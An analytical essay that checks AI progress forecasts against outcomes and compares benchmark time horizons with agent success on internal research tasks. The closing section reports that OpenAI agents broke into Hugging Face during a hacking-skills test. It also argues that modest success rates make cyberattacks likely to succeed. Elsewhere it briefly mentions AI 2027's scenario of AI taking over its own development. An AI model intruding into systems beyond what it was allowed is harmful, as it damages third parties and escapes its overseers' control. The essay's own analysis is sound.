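By late 2026, a few AI forecasts that gave dates could be checked against what had happened. Some forecasters had extended a trend line, others had used a model of AI development, and others had relied on judgement.

### METR's trend of March 2025

METR's first forecast simply extended a straight line on a log chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in a version revised to include OpenAI's o3, puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra 556 days later, on 3 September 2026. These are the time horizons that different trend lines give for that date:

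| Trend line | Doubling time | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of METR's interval | 240 days | 5 hours |
| METR's central estimate | 207 days | 6 hours |
| Fast end of METR's interval | 166 days | 10 hours |
| Models of 2024 only, same paper | 143 days | 15 hours |
| Models since 2024, published January 2026 | 89 days | 76 hours |

Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the measured value was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is six times the central forecast and nearly four times the top of the interval, and task length has doubled every 105 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

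If METR's estimated lengths for its newest tasks were double the true lengths, Astra's time horizon would be 20 hours, still twice the top of the forecast interval. The forecast was also too low on the previous set of tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview at the 16-hour edge of its range on 8 May 2026, the 207-day line had reached just over four hours.

METR's interval didn't account for a change in the pace of growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* did mention that possibility, because o3 was already well above the trend line (p = 0.006).

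The table is an unfair test of the 89-day line, which looks too steep there. METR published the line in January 2026, when most of 2025's growth was already in the data. If the line starts instead from the roughly five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it gives 45 hours for September 2026. That is very close, though partly by luck, since starting from the two ends of Opus 4.5's interval gives 16 and 185 hours.

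METR also forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes just over two doublings. Even if growth slowed to the old pace of one doubling every 207 days, models would reach that level in November 2027. In January 2026, Cotra judged from METR's trend that the time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, which was also too low.

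The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It hasn't arrived yet either, though the forecast still has a year to come true. The tenfold yearly growth in the post's title means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace Faisal reports for November.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group based parts of the scenario on a quantitative model and the rest on judgement.

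Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. Their overall figure was about 0.65, so a year of real progress matched about eight months of the scenario. In July they raised it to about 0.75, based on a preliminary analysis.

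Individual results varied a good deal:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The measured pace of progress can depend heavily on the starting point, as it does for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. Lifland and Kokotajlo start from 72%, so the best score rose by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best score at about 64% when the scenario came out. From that starting point, the score rose by about half the predicted amount.

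Progress in the time horizon at 80% success ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve on the group's website. The first figure is a fair test of the model, but the second is the better guide to whether the chart misled people, because they saw the website's curve.

Another commenter on tdo's posts read that curve as showing four hours by the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 27 minutes. When a curve is steepening, its forecast can be nine times too high even if progress is only some months behind schedule.

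Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which gave them many chances to be lenient. They gave most prominence to an average over categories, which was lower than the mean of 0.75 and median of 0.84 they got by counting every prediction equally. They also published a spreadsheet that lets others check the numbers.

Their verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace is harder to check. The scenario described coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The two authors did not see especially heavy use of agents in this way, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because agents were working more independently. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential forecasting models against outcomes, as they would climate or economic models.

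If progress continues at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Either way, the scenario would be too early by a year or so, a modest error for a forecast of superintelligence. But the calculation assumes that a pace measured from benchmarks and company finances in 2025 also applies to the automation of research, which nobody had yet observed.

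### How the same forecasters changed their minds

The group moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. The first revision, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), concerned the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

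Part of that change came from METR's new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The requirement was his judgement and could not have been derived from a trend in the data.

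Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged the weakness of relying on time horizons, since it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030,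 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was less than three months old, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, the model's forecast was badly wrong and not alarming enough.

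To make new forecasts with the model, they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was then February 2027. But the model had assigned those histories the lowest probabilities, so the result depends on how accurately it predicts what follows an event to which it gave almost no chance. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

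All of this also depends on evidence from one company, which redacted much of it. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and reports that METR's Cotra also wanted more and better concrete evidence.

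Mowshowitz thinks shorter forecasts are reasonable but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also asks why people needed METR's report when the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. The question is fair, because a forecaster who shifts a prediction by about three years after a single report either gave the earlier evidence too little weight or is giving the report too much.

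### Panels and public forecasts

People who forecast by judgement have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave an average 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. Benchmark results suggested that the median expert in the institute's 2026 work was again substantially underestimating progress.

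Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In a separate survey of forecasts for 2025, cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Raising both forecasts would have moved the revenue forecast in the right direction but made the benchmark forecast worse.

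Metaculus, a website, combines public forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive. Sarma and colleagues write that these forecasts had shortened from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, or about 2030. By July 2026 the forecast date had moved later, to October 2032, even though the best time horizons on METR's chart had meanwhile risen much faster than METR's original trend.

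The two movements are compatible. Some Metaculus criteria include robotics, so a model can become much better at software without bringing the date closer. Nobody can say whether the forecasters were right to move the date until it arrives or the event happens. Until then, the changes in the forecast are evidence only of what people believe.

### Solar panels, births and aircraft

Forecasters in other fields have repeatedly predicted that a trend would level off and been wrong. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes charts of solar forecasts from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, in which annual installations stop growing soon after each forecast's date. Actual installations grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to roughly 600 in 2024, doubling every 2.7 years on average.

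These results came from a model of what would happen under stated assumptions about policy, and the agency doesn't present its scenarios as predictions. But many readers used them as forecasts, and the assumptions were wrong in the same direction year after year as panels became cheaper and governments supported them.

Alexander's other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN's statistical model tends to project that very low rates will stabilize or recover, as they had in some countries, but in many places they kept falling. South Korea's rate rose in 2024 for the first time in nine years, but a forecaster who predicts a turning point every year will eventually be right and deserves little credit for the timing.

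The world airspeed record is an example of growth that stopped. Between November 1945 and May 1965 it rose from 976 to 3,332 kilometres an hour, doubling every 11 years. At that pace it would have reached about 6,800 by July 1976. The American SR-71 set a record of 3,530 that month, and no jet has officially beaten it in the 50 years since.

Faster flight was possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown at more than 7,200 kilometres an hour in 1967. Alexander attributes the plateau to the limits of the last generation of engines and a lack of economic and political will to develop another. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute also broke within a few years, because the cost of the compute was growing too fast. In both cases, the cost of the next step was a better guide to when the trend would end than the curve was.

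### How much the record can support

The AI forecasts provide fewer independent tests than they seem to, because METR's line, Cotra's forecast and the AI Futures Project's April revision all used the same series of time horizons. When that series rose faster than expected in 2026, the forecasts based on it were all too low for the same reason, so their errors count as one surprise. If METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, those forecasts were all more accurate than they appear.

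The examples from other fields are also a poor sample. Alexander chose famous failures to make a point about people who predict plateaus, and a writer with the opposite aim could list many trends that stopped. Nobody seems to have picked exponential trends at random and counted how many lasted another five years. Solar power and the airspeed record show that both errors happen, but not how likely each is with AI.

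Forecasters have been scored on their predictions about benchmarks and revenue rather than the harms they warned about. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded predictions for 2025, but the scenario's most dangerous events come later. A correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue is no evidence that the same authors are right about people losing control of AI.

Many warnings of harm are also too vague to score. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. If May 2027 passes without one, that won't show he was wrong, because a reasonable chance could mean 5% or 40%. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it would be impossible to score if one happened.

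Lifland and colleagues do give numbers for one later milestone, AI able to automate all white-collar work. Their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Whether it does will be weak evidence about which of them was right, because the probability of either outcome differs by less than a factor of two between the highest and lowest estimates.

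## Whether the charts match AI's performance in real work

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents finish the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. We can use these figures to test whether METR's chart describes anything beyond METR's tasks. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

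### What OpenAI and Google counted

For its September post, OpenAI had an AI system classify its researchers' requests to coding agents as successes or failures. Task length was the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so the announcement is consistent with the intervention figure.

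The November update counts tasks that agents completed on their own. This is the measure that rose from 23% to 46% between March and October for tasks of two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. The rates differed widely between kinds of work:

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
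| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The second and fourth rows come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If a classifier misses such mistakes, the success rates are too high.

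Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

### From nine hours to 16 minutes

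In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the company figures with METR's chart of the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The best model on that chart is Claude Mythos Preview, at four hours. For newer models, he uses the rough conversion of five ECI points per doubling of task length. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The benchmark-based estimates are almost nine hours for OpenAI and a little over six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

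The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour, without which the gap would be wider. Researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests, and agents' tools sometimes break down, so Naam raises the success rate to compensate. If nobody could have completed a tenth of the requests, a reported success rate of 72% would mean 80% on the rest, and agents would reach the 80% mark on longer tasks. Naam writes that the uncertainty in this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

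Naam also discusses a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is about four times the nine hours implied by Naam's comparison. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, which was also at least four times its 80% horizon. If Todd's figure is for 50% success, the two benchmark estimates roughly agree, and dividing his 30 to 40 hours by Naam's 16 minutes would be misleading.

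### How much of the gap is real

The two sides of the comparison may measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. According to Naam, METR estimated that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths are expert times, a job that METR would list at 160 minutes could appear in OpenAI's data as a 16-minute job. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33 to 3.3 at OpenAI and from 41 to 4.1 at Google.

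Naam correctly replies that the gaps are much more than tenfold, but a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and a factor of 33 is about five. A tenfold difference in how human working time is measured could therefore account for about two thirds of the delay that a 33-fold gap implies. Whether it does depends on whose working time the classifier was estimating, and OpenAI's September post mentions only the time "a human" would take.

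METR and OpenAI also define success differently. Nobody can step in during METR's tasks, so a model that takes a clumsy route still succeeds if its final answer passes. A researcher at OpenAI who sees an agent taking such a route may interrupt to save time, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants, and the agent then loses credit for finishing alone. OpenAI's measure is stricter than METR's in this respect. It is more lenient in another, because researchers choose what to delegate and may keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong.

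People might not reach 80% either. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that METR's human testers completed nearly all the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. Some of those failures were unrelated to difficulty, so the numbers understate human ability. Still, the fair comparison for OpenAI's agents would be a colleague who received the same request and couldn't ask questions.

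The closest thing to such a comparison is a small poll. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The respondents work for the company that makes the agents, but their opinions are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are useful only for 16-minute jobs. An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks of two to four hours can save a lot of time if a person can spot a bad result in ten minutes.

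### Is the gap widening?

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, since a constant gap would change a forecast's dates but not its growth rate. He finds that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a longer period. Fitting METR's formula to the two length groups, and taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for them, gives these horizons:

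| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is a guess about tasks much shorter than those in these two groups. Its October value matches Naam's partly by luck, because this calculation, unlike his, doesn't adjust for bad requests.

According to TechRadar, OpenAI's models were improving by 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the capabilities index. That is 9.6 points over seven months, so by the five-point rule, task length on benchmarks grew 3.8-fold. In OpenAI's own work, it grew 2.6-fold at 50% success and 1.3-fold at 80%. The gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's work therefore widened by a factor of about 1.4 at 50% success and 2.9 at 80%.

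The two rows differ because the agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. That flattens the fitted curve and keeps down the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's test. A mixture of easy and hard tasks has a similar effect. If agents always failed a quarter of the tasks at every length, they couldn't reach an 80% success rate even on the shortest tasks.

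The choice of success rate greatly changes any forecast. At the pace in the first row, OpenAI's agents would complete half of their 40-hour tasks alone by July 2028. At the pace in the second, they would complete 80% of them around 2038. Two months of data can't support either date, but people could quote both as findings from "the real-world data".

Changes in what researchers delegate could distort all of these growth rates. OpenAI found in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level work more often. If the newer tasks are harder than older ones of the same estimated length, the success rates understate the agents' improvement. The post also reports notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the November table. This growth raises the average success rate. For example, if agents completed 79% of monitoring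 tasks and 25% of everything else, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 30% of tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from the choice of tasks.

METR and *AI 2027* had accepted part of Naam's argument before he made it. He acknowledges that METR knew about the advantage experts have, and that *AI 2027* had said real-world times might differ significantly from benchmark times. Those points concern how high the curve is, but the forecasts depend more on how steeply it rises. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is evidence about the slope, but it also relies on a benchmark index. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that speed-up.

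His chart is starting to spread, as METR's did. The political writer Richard Hanania used it to answer a critic who had cited METR's chart and the ECI as evidence that very capable AI is close. OpenAI's agents finish more than a third of four- to eight-hour tasks on their own, but a reader who sees only the 16-minute figure could easily conclude that agents can't do tasks longer than that.

### Developers, maintainers and releases

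Studies from outside the AI companies cover older models, but they test more directly whether benchmark results carry over to the workplace. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and the developers took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

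One of the models the developers used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR's chart was rising steeply at the time. Nobody could have predicted from the chart that AI would slow these developers down. METR's tasks measure what a model can do alone, whereas the developers had to write instructions, wait for the output, read it and fix it, in projects where they already worked quickly.

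*Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025), a workshop by a METR researcher, considers whether the developers were too new to Cursor, the AI code editor they mostly used. It also discusses the J-curve, in which productivity falls while people learn a tool and rises later.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests the slowdown didn't last. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. The first trial's 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about early-2025 tools and about how badly people judge their own speed, but not about the agents of late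 2026.

Code that passes a benchmark's tests may also fall short of what a project's maintainers would accept. METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counts any solution that passes its automatic tests as a complete success, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions, even after METR allowed for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human code. The AI models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected solutions might have been accepted after a short exchange.

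Even acceptable code may not lead to more software. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may prove useful later, or may be improving products in ways that the number of releases doesn't measure.

The last step lags because agents speed up only part of the work. If they do 60% of the work on a project five times as fast and leave the other 40% unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.9 times as fast. Even if they did their 60% instantly, it would go only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI expects that in research, too, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort and become the bottleneck. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but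 the researchers also had much more computing power than the year before.

### What carries over from the test

METR's chart supports the claim that newer models can complete longer software tasks than older ones when the instructions are complete and a program can check the result. OpenAI's records suggest that the direction of the trend carries over to real research, since success rose in both length groups. They don't support reading a number of hours off the chart and expecting an agent to do that much of an employee's work unsupervised. A company that wants to know how much it can delegate would learn more from a few months of its own records, sorted by kind of task, than from the chart. The chart also doesn't support any particular estimate of how much AI will speed up a company's work or AI research as a whole.

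For some dangers, benchmark results may be a better guide to what AI can do than its performance in office work. An attacker breaking into a computer system has a clear goal and usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. The attacker's code doesn't have to be tidy or pass a maintainer's review. An employer would hesitate to rely on an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, but an attacker with a 35% chance against each of five independent targets has an 88% chance of getting into at least one.

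Witkin points out that few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, whereas an intruder who makes a mistake can alert the defenders and lose access. This makes hacking harder than a benchmark suggests, but mistakes do little to stop an attacker when nobody is watching or when the attacker can move on to another target.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were still failing at much of the research work its staff gave them, but some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI put extra restrictions on GPT-6 Astra after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities, and in September it classified the model at that level. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on Astra's pre-training credited people with every central idea behind it.
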